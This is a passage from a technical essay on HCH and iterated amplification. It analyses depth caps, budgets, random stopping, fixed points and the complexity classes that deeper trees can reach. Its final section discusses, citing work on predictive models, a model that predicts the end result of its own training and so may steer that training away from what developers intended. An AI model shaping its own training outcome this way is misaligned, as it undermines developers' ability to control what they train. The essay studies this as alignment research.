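A budget makes the answers unique, but entries for different budgets can disagree. A Hugh who writes the opposite of what he reads, for example, says "yes" at one budget and "no" at the next. Christiano's definition also requires the machine to answer as Hugh would with that same machine, whereas a budgeted machine answers as Hugh would with a slightly worse one. Finally, a persuasive mistake can still spread up the tree even though the tree ends.

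Programmers already use depth caps. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a system that surrounds a language model with tools and planning software and can start copies of itself to work on parts of a task. Those copies can start further copies, down to a configurable limit (3 by default) meant to prevent "unbounded tree growth". A depth cap doesn't limit width, though. The copies can write scripts that start one subagent for each entry in a file. If every agent did this for 100 entries, the three levels below the top would hold 1,010,100 subagents. Hugh can likewise write a program that sends a million questions, so a cap of 2 would allow a tree of a trillion people.

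### Dividing a budget among sub-questions

To limit the size of the tree, the budget has to cover everyone in it. Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* treats this as an algorithm design problem in which each task allows at most n calls to a worker who has 15 minutes per call.

A single counter for the whole tree would enforce that limit, but the answers would then depend on the order in which people worked. If the copies on the first lemma start earlier and use up the counter, the copy on the second must work alone. Giving each person a separate budget avoids this. In the scheme that Ought describes in its review of amplification methods, the worker decides how much of her budget each sub-question may use at most. The reply includes the amount used, and she subtracts that from what she has. Christiano's implementation of ALBA, an early version of iterated amplification,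 works this way.

Let Hugh's budget b be the number of people who may work below him. Each sub-question uses one unit of the budget for the copy who receives it, plus one for each person working below that copy. By induction, a tree with budget b has at most b + 1 people. With budget 0, Hugh is alone. With a larger budget, the tree under each sub-question has no more people than its share of the budget, and the shares add up to at most b. The tree can still reach b levels below Hugh, because he and each copy may use their whole budget on one sub-question.

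The table gives the largest possible tree, counting the top Hugh, if nobody asks more than ten questions.

| Starting budget | Budget falls by one at each level | Budget divided among sub-questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,111 people | 4 people |
| 9 | 1,111,111,111 people | 10 people |
| 1,110 | a number written as 1,111 ones | 1,111 people |

If every copy splits its budget evenly among ten questions, a budget of 1,110 lasts three levels. Each copy directly under the top Hugh has 110 left after counting himself, each copy at the next level has 10, and the thousand copies at the bottom have none. The tournament of 1,024 essays needs a falling budget of 9 or a divided budget of 1,022. With the divided budget, the copy who receives each half of the pile has 510 left after counting himself.

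Dividing a budget takes judgment. Suppose Hugh has a budget of 60 and a conjecture that needs three lemmas. Proving lemma A takes 50 people, B and C take two each, and Hugh doesn't know which is hard. If he allows 20 for each and asks about A first, the attempt fails after using all 20, and the remaining 40 are too few to try again. If he starts with B and C, he gets most of their shares back and has 56 left for A. This works only if he waits for each reply before sending the next question, which uses none of his time while his clock is stopped.

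He could instead start each lemma with an allowance of one person, and double it and ask again whenever it runs out. A lemma that needs R people then uses fewer than 4R in all, since the last allowance is below 2R and the earlier ones add up to less than the last. Lemma A would use 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 50 = 113 people, almost twice his budget. If the copies below him do the same, the waste multiplies from level to level. For a system that keeps unfinished work open, Ought's best guess is a share that starts small and can grow later, which avoids repeating work.

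Limiting the number of people in the tree matters only if real people have to answer the questions. In iterated amplification, each extra level takes one more round of training, however many questions each person asks. A budget that falls at each level therefore requires little training, and dividing the budget among subquestions would save little.

### Whether Hugh should know what is left

In a comment on Christiano's post, Kennaway asked whether the last Hugh knows that he is the last. A Hugh who divides his budget has to know, but under a depth cap or a falling budget, the designers can choose whether to tell him.

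Hugh can plan better if he knows whether the copies below him will have help. In the four-ledger example, his total at depth 1 was wrong because he sent three of the ledgers to a single copy, who had to guess. If he knows that the copies will have no help, he can send each of the three to a different copy, so nobody has to guess and the total is right.

Designers of software agents tend to provide the number. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), an agent that directs other models receives its total budget in its instructions. Each time it has used another tenth, it receives a count of what it has used and what remains, and after nine tenths it receives an order to finish. If it doesn't finish, the system submits whatever the latest worker produced. Charlie Steiner, in his post on attractors, similarly imagined safeguards that would hurry the human to a decision if the tree might not end.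 Hurrying him doesn't guarantee an end, because he may still ask one more question, so a hard cutoff like the automatic submission is needed.

A cutoff should also leave enough resources to produce an answer. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) describes a search method for language-model agents that stops expanding its search when the agent runs out of tool calls or has only a small share of its text allowance left. If the agent has no answer by then, the method forces one from the most promising unfinished line of work. HCH needs no such reserve when the budget counts people, because a Hugh with a budget of zero still has his own two days to work on an answer. But he starts with only his question, so the Hugh above him should include any useful partial results in it.

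The argument for hiding the budget from Hugh is that his answer should depend only on the question. If he ignores the budget and every chain of questions ends, his answer stops changing once the budget is large enough. If he takes the budget into account, he might feel obliged to use all of it and order another review of his answer whenever the budget allows one. Each budget would still give one answer, but that answer might keep changing as the budget grows.

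Hugh can still work out how many levels are below him if the number is hidden. If he has no machine, the answer is 0. Otherwise, he asks the machine the same question and adds 1 to its reply. In a tree with a cap of n, the top Hugh correctly answers n. Since any Hugh can find the number by asking one question, it seems better to tell him and ask that he use it only for planning.

### Random direct answers

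Demski's other suggestion was a chance of stopping at random. Suppose that whenever a copy of Hugh receives a question, he has no machine with probability e, and gives his unaided answer. Otherwise he works as usual. The draws are independent, and they include the Hugh at the top. If u is the table of unaided answers, the fixed-point equation becomes

p = e × u + (1 − e) × T(p).

Unlike the variant in Hubinger's footnote, which mixes T(p) with p, this mixture moves the fixed points.

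Random direct answers give a consistent policy to Hughs who ask one question. Let x be Hugh's chance of saying "yes" and u his chance of saying it unaided. When e is 10%, the Hugh who repeats the machine's reply has x = 0.1u + 0.9x, so x = u. The Hugh who reverses the reply, and who says "yes" unaided, has x = 0.1 + 0.9(1 − x), so x is 52.6%. For the malaria questions, where unaided Hugh says "yes" to the vaccine and "no" to the drugs, the chances of "yes" are 52.6% and 47.4%. The Hugh who adds 1 to the machine's number without limit had no consistent policy before, but now has one. If his unaided answer is 1, his answers average 10. In all these cases, a chain reaches n levels below the top with probability 0.9ⁿ, so it ends with probability 1 and involves ten people on average.

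When Hugh asks several questions, each copy who consults the machine closes no question and opens k new ones. Let f be the probability that the tree ends. Either the top Hugh answers directly, or all k trees below him end, so

f = e + (1 − e) × fᵏ.

One solution is always f = 1. The chance that the tree ends within n levels is e when n = 0 and rises with n toward the smallest solution, so the tree ends with probability 1 unless there is a solution below 1. Plotted against f, the right-hand side never bends downward and meets the diagonal at f = 1 with slope k(1 − e). If that slope is above 1, the curve is below the diagonal just before f = 1 and must meet it again at a smaller f. If the slope is at most 1, there is no solution below 1, except in the trivial case of k = 1 and e = 0, where every f is a solution.

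So the tree ends with probability 1 exactly when the branching number k(1 − e), the average number of sub-questions per person, is at most 1. Francis Galton and Henry Watson studied this kind of process in the 1870s to find out when family names die out. The modern theorem for family names has the same form, with sons in place of sub-questions.

For three questions and e = 1/2, the equation is f = 1/2 + f³/2. Dividing out the solution f = 1 leaves f² + f − 1 = 0, so the probability that a tree ends is f = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. More than a third of the trees never end, even though each copy has a one-half chance of answering directly.

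| Questions per person | Smallest e that makes every tree end | Trees that end at e = 10% | Trees that end at e = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | anything above 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 11.1% | 100% |
| 3 | 2/3 | 10.1% | 61.8% |
| 10 | 9/10 | 10.0% | 50.0% |

Below the threshold, the trees that end are mostly those in which the top Hugh answered alone. If people ask varying numbers of questions but never more than k, the same e is still enough to make the tree end, because leaving out questions can only make the tree smaller. Above the threshold, the average tree has 1/(1 − k(1 − e)) people, which is ten for three questions and e = 70%. At exactly e = 2/3, the threshold for three questions, every tree ends but the average size is infinite.

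The drawback is that most of the people don't consult anyone. A Hugh who asks ten questions must work alone nine times out of ten, and exempting the Hugh at the top helps only with his own answer. Work that splits neatly suffers most. In the tournament of 1,024 essays, suppose that a copy without a machine reads two of his essays at random and names the better one. At e = 1% the best essay wins 92% of the time, since only an interruption on the path between it and the top can hurt it. But e = 1% doesn't guarantee that the tree ends when a Hugh asks two questions and might loop. That guarantee needs e = 1/2, and then the best essay wins about 1% of the time, even though the essay tree would have ended without any interruptions.

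### How much the deep levels can matter

Random direct answers also limit how much cutting the tree off can change the answer. Suppose p is a fixed point of the new equation, and compare two trees with the same draws and identical behavior by the copies down to depth n. In the first, the copies at depth n have no machine to consult. In the second, their machine replies from p, so the top Hugh's answer is a draw from p. The two trees are the same if no copy at depth n wants to consult a machine. So the chance that cutting the tree at depth n changes the answer is at most the chance that the tree reaches depth n + 1.

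The chance that the tree reaches depth n + 1 is at most the average number of people at that depth, which is (k(1 − e))ⁿ⁺¹. With one question and e = 10%, the error is below 1% from depth 43 onward. With three questions and e = 70%, the bound on the error at depth 10 is 31%, but the exact chance of reaching the next level, from the recursion for f, is only 3.3%. At the threshold, e = 2/3, the chance falls very slowly and is still about 1% at depth 100.

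The bound also gives another proof of uniqueness. For every n, any two fixed points differ by at most the chance of reaching depth n + 1, so they are equal if the tree ends with probability 1. The bound also shows when Demski's commenter can disregard a crude first layer. At e = 70% and three questions, the fourth level above the bottom still depends on the bottom with probability up to 9%. If each person had only a small chance of asking anything, four layers would be enough.

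### Two thresholds

If the tree may go on forever, the bound never reaches zero. The fixed point may still be unique, because Hugh asks many questions whose replies don't change his answer.

The majority vote among three copies, whose fixed points were 0, 1/2 and 1 without interruptions, shows the gap. Let x be Hugh's chance of being right and u the same chance when he works alone. With random direct answers,

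x = e × u + (1 − e) × (3x² − 2x³).

Suppose unaided Hugh is right 90% of the time and e is 10%. The equation then has three solutions, near 0.13, 0.38 and 0.99. At the lowest, the machine is wrong 87% of the time, even though everyone in the tree is competent and one person in ten ignores the machine and is right 90% of the time. These direct answers contribute 9 of the 13 percentage points. The other 4 come from votes, which usually go the wrong way because most of the voters have consulted earlier votes that also went the wrong way.

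| e | Fixed points if unaided Hugh is right 90% of the time | Fixed points if unaided Hugh is right 50% of the time | Trees that end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13%, 38%, 99% | 6%, 50%, 94% | 10% |
| 20% | 98% | 15%, 50%, 85% | 21% |
| 1/3 | 96% | 50% | 37% |
| 1/2 | 95% | 50% | 62% |
| 2/3 | 93% | 50% | 100% |

If Hugh is right 90% of the time unaided, the solution is unique once e reaches about 12.6%. If he is undecided, it is unique once e reaches exactly 1/3. Let x = 1/2 + d. The equation for the undecided Hugh becomes d = (1 − e)(1.5d − 2d³), which has solutions other than d = 0 only if 1.5(1 − e) is above 1. The slope of the right-hand side is never more than 1.5(1 − e), so e = 1/3 is enough whatever Hugh's unaided accuracy. Termination requires e to be at least 2/3.

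The two thresholds differ because whether the tree ends depends on how many questions each person asks, three here, while whether the answer is unique depends on how many of the replies are decisive. A copy's vote matters only if the other two copies disagree, which happens at most half the time, so on average at most 1.5 of the three votes are decisive. Between 1/3 and 2/3, the equation has one solution even though some trees never end. In that range, one can compute the answer from the equation or from finite trees, but can't count on getting it by assembling copies and waiting.

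Demski's proposal can therefore fail in two ways if he meant that each copy stops independently. With three questions and a 10% chance of stopping, the tree is infinite nine times out of ten, and a weird fixed point survives. The text M that persuades its readers to write M again survives too. If 10% of the copies in that example now have no machine, and so never write M, the equation becomes

x = 0.9 × (1 − (1 − 0.2x)¹⁰),

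and M can still make up 70% of the answers, against 84% before. M disappears from the fixed points once e reaches 1/2. Making the tree surely end would take 9/10, since each copy asks ten questions.

His reasoning is sound if the tree is finite, because there is then only one fixed point and somebody must have written any text that appears in it. A chance of stopping makes the tree finite only if the chance is large enough to offset the number of questions people ask.

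When there are several fixed points, finite trees still approach one of them as they get deeper. If the Hughs at the bottom of the majority tree are right 90% of the time, deeper trees approach the 99% fixed point. They would approach the 13% fixed point only if the answers at the bottom were right less than 38% of the time. Adding a generous depth cap to a small e therefore rules out the 13% fixed point here, but the guarantee then comes from the cap.

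### One random depth for the whole tree

Demski's words also fit another rule. He described stopping as "not allowing the tree to be expanded any further", which could mean that one draw stops the entire tree. Suppose we draw a depth once, choosing n with probability e(1 − e)ⁿ, and then run depth-n HCH. Whatever k is, the tree ends, because every draw is a finite number. The answer to each question has the probabilities

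e × HCH₀ + e(1 − e) × HCH₁ + e(1 − e)² × HCH₂ + …,

which always add up to 1. There is no equation to solve, so there can't be a weird solution.

If Hugh asks at most one question, a single random depth gives the same probabilities as independent draws, because the tree is a chain whose length has the same distribution under both rules. If he asks more, the probabilities can differ. Suppose a third malaria question asks whether the vaccine and the drugs will share the same fate. Hugh puts each of the two earlier questions to the machine and compares the replies, answering "yes" if they match or if he has no machine. When the whole tree is cut off at one depth, the replies always differ, so he says "yes" only when he has no machine, which happens 10% of the time with e = 10%. With independent draws, the replies come from chains of independent lengths and agree about half the time, so Hugh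 says "yes" 55% of the time.

The example also shows that the averaged table isn't a fixed point. It gives 52.6% for the vaccine and 47.4% for the drugs, and a Hugh who consulted it would get two matching replies about half the time. For a Hugh who always behaves the same way, as e shrinks, the averages approach the average over the cycle that his finite trees settle into. This gives a definite answer where deeper trees give none, but it may average two positions that Hugh held without doubt.

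Some trees will also be enormous. If everybody asks ten questions and e is 10%, then 12% of draws give a depth of 20 or more, which means at least 10²⁰ people, and the average size is infinite. Size matters less in training, where a depth of 20 takes only 20 rounds. It is also easy to draw the depth uniformly from a fixed range, such as 20 to 39. This excludes shallow trees, in which Hugh gets little or no help, and averages exactly over any cycle whose length divides 20, provided the trees are deep enough to have entered it.

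### Choosing among the devices

The table assumes that no one asks more than k questions, with k at least 2.

| Device | Does every tree end? | Is the answer unique? | Largest tree | Main cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth cap n | Yes | Yes, for a given base case | 1 + k + … + kⁿ people | The answer may still depend on n and on guesses at the bottom | Training in rounds, where width is cheap |
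| Budget that falls by at least one | Yes | Yes, for each starting budget | The same as for a cap equal to the budget | Hugh may behave differently because he knows the number | Work whose parts need different depths |
| Budget b divided among sub-questions | Yes | Yes, for each starting budget | b + 1 people | Hugh must guess how much each part needs | Paying real people or computers for each call |
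| Independent random direct answers | Only if e is at least 1 − 1/k | Yes if every tree ends; sometimes for smaller e | No limit | Most copies work alone when e is large enough to guarantee an end | Questions passed along a single chain, where any e above 0 is enough |
| One random depth for the whole tree | Yes | Yes, for a given base case and distribution of depths | No limit, unless the depth has a maximum | The answer is an average over depths and may not be a fixed point | Answers that cycle as the tree deepens |

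## Choosing a depth: what deeper trees can compute

If we treat Hugh as an algorithm, we can use complexity theory to describe fairly exactly what extra levels let the tree compute. Complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them.

### Hugh as an algorithm

Hubinger worked out much of this account in July 2020, in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. He was comparing several ways of training AI systems, and he took the method from a paper by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues on debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Let n be the length of the question that the top Hugh receives. Four classes of problems matter:

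- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, meaning at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in n.
- R contains every problem that some program always solves, with no limit on time or memory.

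Each class contains the one before it. EXP is provably larger than P, and R is provably larger than EXP, but whether PSPACE equals P and whether it equals EXP are both open questions.

Hubinger assumes that the human can solve exactly the problems in P when working alone, and that he can consult the model as he works. This Hugh differs from the one with two days and gigabyte files because his working time grows with n. It has to grow because complexity classes describe how a problem scales, and a finite list of questions doesn't scale. We also need to limit the length of every text in the tree to a polynomial in the length of the top question. If the limit depended on each node's own question instead, the texts could grow a little at each level and become enormous far down.

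A proposal "accesses" a class, in Hubinger's sense, if for every problem in the class the human has a strategy with which any optimally trained model answers correctly. For a Hugh who always behaves the same way, the optimal models in HCH training are the fixed points of the consult map, so a strategy with several fixed points counts only if all of them answer the problem correctly. Hubinger proved only that HCH can solve certain problems. The matching limits on what HCH can solve are also short to prove, and the two sets of results give this table for well-founded questions.

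| Depth | What the copies send each other | Problems the tree can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, whatever n is | Short texts | P |
| Polynomial in n | Short texts | PSPACE |
| Exponential in n, or unlimited | Short texts | EXP |
| Unlimited | Texts with pointers to other texts | R |

The first row has a short proof. If nobody asks more than n² questions, a tree with three levels below the top has roughly n⁶ people at most, each doing polynomial work, so one ordinary computer could do all the work in polynomial time. Any other fixed depth gives a different power of n, which is still a polynomial.

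### Polynomial depth

The standard example of a problem in PSPACE is deciding whether a quantified formula is true. A quantified formula is a logical statement about variables that can each be true or false, such as "for every x there is a y such that x and y differ", which is true. Hugh can evaluate one by removing one variable at a time. He asks the machine about the formula with the first variable set to true, and again with it set to false. If the formula begins with "there is", he answers "true" when at least one reply is "true". If it begins with "for every", he answers "true" only when both replies are "true". A copy who receives a formula with no variables left works out its value directly.

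With v variables, the tree has v levels below the top and 2^(v+1) − 1 people. For 20 variables that is 2,097,151 people, each with an easy task. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved in the 1970s that a polynomial-time program can translate any problem in PSPACE into a quantified formula, so a tree of polynomial depth can solve any such problem.

A more direct proof doesn't need the translation. Take a Turing machine that solves the problem with polynomial memory, and call its state, head position and tape contents at one moment a snapshot. A snapshot is short enough to send. Suppose Hugh receives a snapshot and must report the one 2ᵏ steps later. He asks for the snapshot after half that many steps, then sends that snapshot and asks for the one the same number of steps later. When k is 0, he works out the single step himself. Once the machine halts, its snapshot stays the same. There are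 only 2ᵐ snapshots of m bits, and a machine that halts can't repeat one before halting, so it halts within 2ᵐ steps and m levels are enough.

Hubinger's proof for PSPACE uses the same chain as the earlier argument about halting, with one step of the machine per copy. For a machine that runs for 2²⁰ steps, the chain has about a million levels with one person on each. Halving uses about twice as many people but only 20 levels. The reduction in depth doesn't matter to Hubinger's definition, which concerns fixed points, but it would matter a great deal in iterated amplification, where each level requires a round of training.

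No tree of polynomial depth with short texts can do more than PSPACE, because a computer can evaluate the tree by following one path at a time. It simulates the top Hugh, and when he asks a question, it saves his notes and simulates the copy who receives it. When that copy answers, the computer passes the answer up, erases the copy's notes and continues with the Hugh above. It never stores more than one person's notes per level, so the formula with 20 variables requires notes for 21 people rather than two million. The running time may be exponential, which PSPACE allows.

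In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved the corresponding results for the alternating Turing machine, which closely resembles HCH. This machine can split into copies that each take a different next step and report only to the parent that started them. Depending on its state, the parent accepts if any of its copies accepts or only if all of them do. *Favorite Theorems* (2006), a post on a computational complexity blog, describes this as a game in which one player chooses the next step in the "any" states and an opponent chooses it in the "all" states. The machine accepts if the first player has a winning strategy.

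Alternating machines solve exactly the problems in PSPACE when given polynomial time, and exactly those in EXP when given polynomial memory. The machine's time corresponds to the length of a path through Hugh's tree, and its memory to the length of each question. Hugh has more freedom because he can read one reply before choosing his next question, and he can receive a whole text, while a parent process in the machine receives only accept or reject. This freedom shortens the proofs without enlarging the classes. For example, to check whether a long run leads from one snapshot to another, an alternating machine has to guess the middle snapshot and then check both halves, whereas Hugh can ask for the middle snapshot.

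Chandra and colleagues also define acceptance by a least fixed point, starting with every configuration unlabeled. Unlike Hugh, a parent in their machine can report before all its copies have replied. If it needs every copy to accept and one has rejected, it rejects even if another never finishes. Hugh could safely do the same if he answered early only when no missing reply could change what he writes.

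### Exponential depth

The halving strategy can fail for a machine that runs for an exponential number of steps, because the machine may fill an exponential length of tape, making its snapshot too long for Hugh to read. Hubinger at first proved only that HCH with short texts reaches PSPACE. A commenter on his post sketched a proof that it reaches EXP. Hubinger replied that he was already preparing such a proof, and he published it on 22 July 2020.

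His version replaces the snapshot with questions about one square of tape at a time. A state question asks what state the machine is in after i steps and which symbol is under its head. A symbol question asks which symbol is j squares to the right of the head after i steps, with negative j for squares to the left. Hugh works as follows.

1. If i is 0, he reads the answer off the machine's starting position.
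2. For a later state question, he asks three questions about step i − 1: the state question, and the symbol questions for the squares immediately to the left and right of the head. The machine's rules then tell him the new state, the symbol the machine writes and the direction in which the head moves, so he knows what is now under the head.
3. For a later symbol question, he asks the state question for step i − 1 and works out the head's movement h, which is −1, 0 or 1. The square now at distance j was at distance j + h before the move. If j + h is 0, the machine has just written on that square and Hugh knows the symbol. Otherwise he asks the symbol question for step i − 1 and distance j + h.
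4. For the original question, he calculates an upper limit on the machine's running time and asks the state question for that step. The machine will have halted by then, and its final state gives the verdict.

The questions stay short because a step number has far fewer digits than the run has steps. A run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps needs step numbers of only 31 digits, and the distance from the head needs no more digits than that because it can't exceed the number of steps. But the tree has one level for every step, so its depth is exponential.

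The tree is also extremely repetitive. Following a machine for 20 steps can take about 93 million copies of Hugh, although there are at most 441 different questions to ask. This suggests how to prove the matching limit. If every question has at most m bits, there are fewer than 2^(m+1) questions, so a computer can put them all in a table and build up the least fixed point. With N questions, this takes at most N passes over N entries, and each entry requires a polynomial amount of work and some searching through the table. The total is polynomial in N, and therefore exponential in n. Chandra and colleagues use the same tabulation for alternating machines with limited memory.

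So as long as the texts are short, trees of exponential depth can compute everything that trees of unlimited depth can. Polynomial depth would be enough only if PSPACE equaled EXP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* proves a similar pair of results for language models that call themselves, with a limit on how much text each call can see. With unlimited depth and a polynomial limit on text, such models can solve exactly the problems in EXP. With constant depth they reach PSPACE, whereas a Hugh with constant depth reaches only P. This is because Hugh has a deadline, while the paper limits the length of each call's text but not its working time, so a single call can keep making further calls for exponentially long.

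### Pointers

In a variant called strong HCH, messages may include pointers, which refer to text without copying it, and that text may contain further pointers. Hubinger's post shows that this variant reaches R.

The proof again uses the chain in which each copy works out one step, but stores the tape as two linked lists, one for each side of the head. Each item in a list holds one symbol and a pointer to the next item away from the head. When the head moves right, Hugh creates an item containing the symbol the machine has just written and a pointer to the old left-hand list. This item becomes the start of the new left-hand list. He then follows the pointer to the right-hand list, reads the first symbol, which is now under the head, and keeps the pointer to the rest. Apart from copying out the original problem, each step takes him the same short time however long the tape is. The chain ends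 when the machine halts, so HCH can solve any problem for which some machine always halts. If every tree finishes, HCH can't solve any other problems, because a program could run the tree.

This result needs a stronger idealization than the others. Hugh has to be able to pass on a pointer without seeing the address, as a person clicks a link, because addresses get longer as the store of texts grows, and in a long enough computation he couldn't copy one out. The limit on text length matters just as much. If each copy's working time could grow with the length of his question, he could pass on a tape one square longer than the one he received, and ordinary text would reach R without pointers.

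### What shrinks in each proof

Because Hubinger's definition requires every optimal model to be right, each proof has to show that all fixed points agree about the problem. As described earlier, the proofs do this by using questions that shrink. At each level, the quantified formula has one fewer variable, and k falls by one in the halving strategy. In the proof for EXP, every sub-question concerns the previous step, whatever the machine replies, so Hugh can't end up in a loop even if the model is badly wrong.

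In the chains of snapshots, the number of steps left before the Turing machine halts decreases, although no number in the question does and Hugh may not know how many steps are left. Hubinger's proof is by induction on the number of steps left. The induction determines the answer to the original problem but not the whole table, because the machine might run forever if started from some snapshots that it never reaches in the original problem. The entries for those snapshots could be anything, but no copy working on the original problem asks about them.

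A countdown would remove even this gap for machines with limited memory. Chandra and colleagues add one to their alternating machines, starting at the largest number of configurations that the memory allows. It takes up only as much memory as the machine already uses, and the machine rejects if the countdown reaches zero. For problems in EXP, Hugh's step numbers already work as a countdown. For problems in R generally, he may be unable to calculate a limit in the time he has. Somebody must then know that the Turing machine always halts, which no general test can establish.

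### Objections to the proofs

One commenter on Hubinger's post argued that these results are bad news. A fixed point of HCH would solve problems outside P, which the commenter said no physical machine can do, so no machine we build could answer as the fixed point does. The existing arguments for the safety of HCH and similar proposals are about fixed points, so they wouldn't show that an actual trained system was safe.

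Another commenter noted that this reasoning assumes P doesn't contain PSPACE, which nobody has proved. The later result for EXP doesn't need that assumption, since EXP is known to contain problems outside P. Hubinger accepted the general point that arguments about the optimum don't automatically apply to real models, but denied that this necessarily counts against a proposal, since it only means that people need guarantees that hold away from the optimum.

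I think the objection is sound if Hugh takes on the hardest problems of every size. With 300 variables, the formula tree would need about 4 × 10⁹⁰ people, and no known algorithm finds the answer efficiently. But the objection doesn't show that HCH is out of reach when Hugh's questions are easier. The trees for the ledgers and the essays involve only a polynomial amount of work, however many people they contain, and a machine could reproduce them at any realistic size.

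Commenters also objected to the assumption about humans. One pointed out that he can solve any satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, although satisfiability in general is one of the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. He can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty scales, but a person has limited resources. Another commenter added that membership in P guarantees only that a fast algorithm exists. Printing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is in P, since a program can contain the proof, but that doesn't help someone who doesn't have the proof.

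Hubinger answered that the proofs work somewhat like analogies, which help in judging how powerful different proposals are in theory. The commenter who had described human limits agreed, but found these analogies less convincing than the original one for debate. The proofs simulate Turing machines, and he didn't expect any of the proposals to work that way in practice. The proof for debate narrows a disagreement down step by step, as real debaters might. Hubinger had explained that he used Turing machines because he isn't a complexity theorist and wasn't confident about the standard hardest problems in these classes. The formula strategy partly answers the commenter's complaint. To find out whether any plan survives every objection, Hugh asks about each plan, and the copies ask about each objection to it.

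The formula strategy also works if the last step is a judgment that nobody can write as a program, such as whether a reply to an objection is convincing. The Hughs at the bottom make the judgments, and the Hughs above combine the results. The limits also hold if the computer simulating the tree can ask Hugh for his judgment. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* states its limits in this form, treating the language model and its tools as black boxes. Some theorems about checking the claims of a more powerful party don't extend to such judgments, because they rewrite the whole problem as algebra.

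The paper's experiments are some evidence that this kind of search helps real models. In its SAT test, the model must decide whether any choice of true and false satisfies a formula, and it does this much as Hugh would, by fixing one variable per call. A small model fine-tuned on such searches was right 98% of the time on easy problems, 95% on medium ones and 64% on hard ones, which it hadn't seen in training. Guessing gives 50%. The larger models got at most 53% on the hard problems, but the researchers only prompted them, so the test doesn't show whether the small model did better because of recursion or because of its training.

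A second test, on a tiny Go board, is fairer because it compares three models of the same size trained on the same searches. The recursive model reproduced 92% of new searches exactly, against 73% and 71% for the others. On searches longer than those in training, it reproduced 39%, against 1% and 6%. Recursion helped, but the recursive model was still far from a perfect imitation on the longer searches.

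### Ten levels

The classes describe what happens as n grows without limit, so they give little guidance about a particular tree, such as cousin_it's, which has ten levels and gives each person one day and ten questions. But we can work out how large a formula that tree can evaluate. With ten questions, a copy can set three variables at once, since there are only eight ways to set them. The nine levels below the top therefore handle 27 variables. If one Hugh can evaluate a formula with ten variables in a day, the tree can evaluate one with 37, and each further level adds three more.

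Research is less like searching through cases, because later work builds on earlier work, but the tree can handle this too. In the relay described earlier, each copy improves the notes of the one before. Written as a chain, a million shifts need a million levels. But a Hugh with ten questions can ask one copy to carry the notes through the first tenth of the shifts, pass the result to another copy for the next tenth, and so on. If each copy divides its share the same way, a million shifts need only six levels below the top. Cousin_it's nine levels give a billion one-day shifts in a row, or about 2.7 million years of consecutive work, with the other 111 million people only passing notes along.

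So a depth of ten levels doesn't prevent the tree from learning general relativity from scratch, which Christiano guessed it roughly could do. The length of the day is the tighter limit, because each copy has to read the notes, understand them and add something before his day ends. Pointers help, because the notes can grow into a library from which each copy reads only the pages he needs. But if a person can't become fluent in calculus in a day, as cousin_it objected, a page of calculus may be useless to him however easily he can find it. More levels would then only add copies who fail in the same way, and a longer day might help more than a deeper tree. Cousin_it asked Christiano to describe a typical day for people at different levels of the tree, but Christiano didn't reply in that thread.

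## Which solution a trained model settles on

Each perfect round of iterated amplification applies the consult map T to the current model, which adds one level to the tree. A run that stops after n rounds computes a finite tree with n levels of Hughs. The Hughs at the bottom consult the starting model, which is the base case. If that model imitates unaided Hugh, as in Harth's version, the result is HCHₙ.

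*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) instead started from a model that answers at random. Christiano and his colleagues reasoned that the first round then amounts to learning from the human alone, since the model's replies are useless to him. That is right if he can recognize a useless reply, but a random "yes" looks like any other "yes". The Hugh who reports the majority view of three copies would therefore say "yes" exactly half the time, until a small training error tipped him toward one answer and later rounds magnified the bias.

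### Small steps instead of full rounds

In practice, a model often moves only part of the way toward its target before the target changes. For a yes-or-no question, let f(x) be Hugh's chance of saying "yes" when the machine says it with probability x. If the model moves a fraction a of the way at each step, then

new x = x + a × (f(x) − x).

In Hubinger's variant, the model itself answers a constant fraction, 1 − a, of the questions, so the fixed points are the same for every a above 0.

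But the step size affects which fixed points training can reach. Let s be the slope of f at a fixed point. Each step of size a multiplies a small distance from that point by 1 + a(s − 1). With full rounds, a is 1 and the distance shrinks only if s is between −1 and 1. With small enough steps, it shrinks whenever s is below 1.

For the Hugh who writes the opposite of the machine's reply, s is −1. Full rounds make his answer alternate forever, but a model that moves halfway reaches 50% in one step. With the same half steps, the answer to "Is this question controversial?", which varied chaotically with depth, settles at about 74%. Gradual training can therefore end at a consistent policy that the finite trees never approach. Small steps don't make the vote among three copies settle at the undecided fixed point, because s is 1.5 there, so the outcome still depends on which answer the starting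 model favors.

### A model that predicts the end of its own training

So far, the model has only imitated Hugh with the current machine. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al.) treats a large language model as a predictor of the world, which infers what situation produced a text and continues the text accordingly. In amplification, such a model trains on its own outputs, and it might instead come to predict what the finished model will say.

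They argue that this could be harmless. If the model predicts the result of the training, it predicts what the developers were going to get anyway, so the outcome should be no worse and the training faster. But they also warn that the model might predict something other than the result of the training, and that its early predictions might change that result.

Suppose first that an early model jumps to L, the table that training would have reached without the jump. If L is a fixed point, the later rounds don't change it and the argument holds. If it isn't, they add more levels to L, and the developers get a deeper tree than they planned. For the Hugh who reverses the reply, an odd number of extra levels changes a "yes" to a "no".

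A good predictor would also take into account that later rounds start from its own answers. With m rounds left, its prediction p comes true if applying T m times to p gives p back. Every fixed point of T meets this condition, but other tables can too. In the malaria example, each round swaps the answers about the vaccine and the drugs. If an even number of rounds is left, any pair of answers comes true, including "yes" for the vaccine and "no" for the drugs, which isn't a fixed point.

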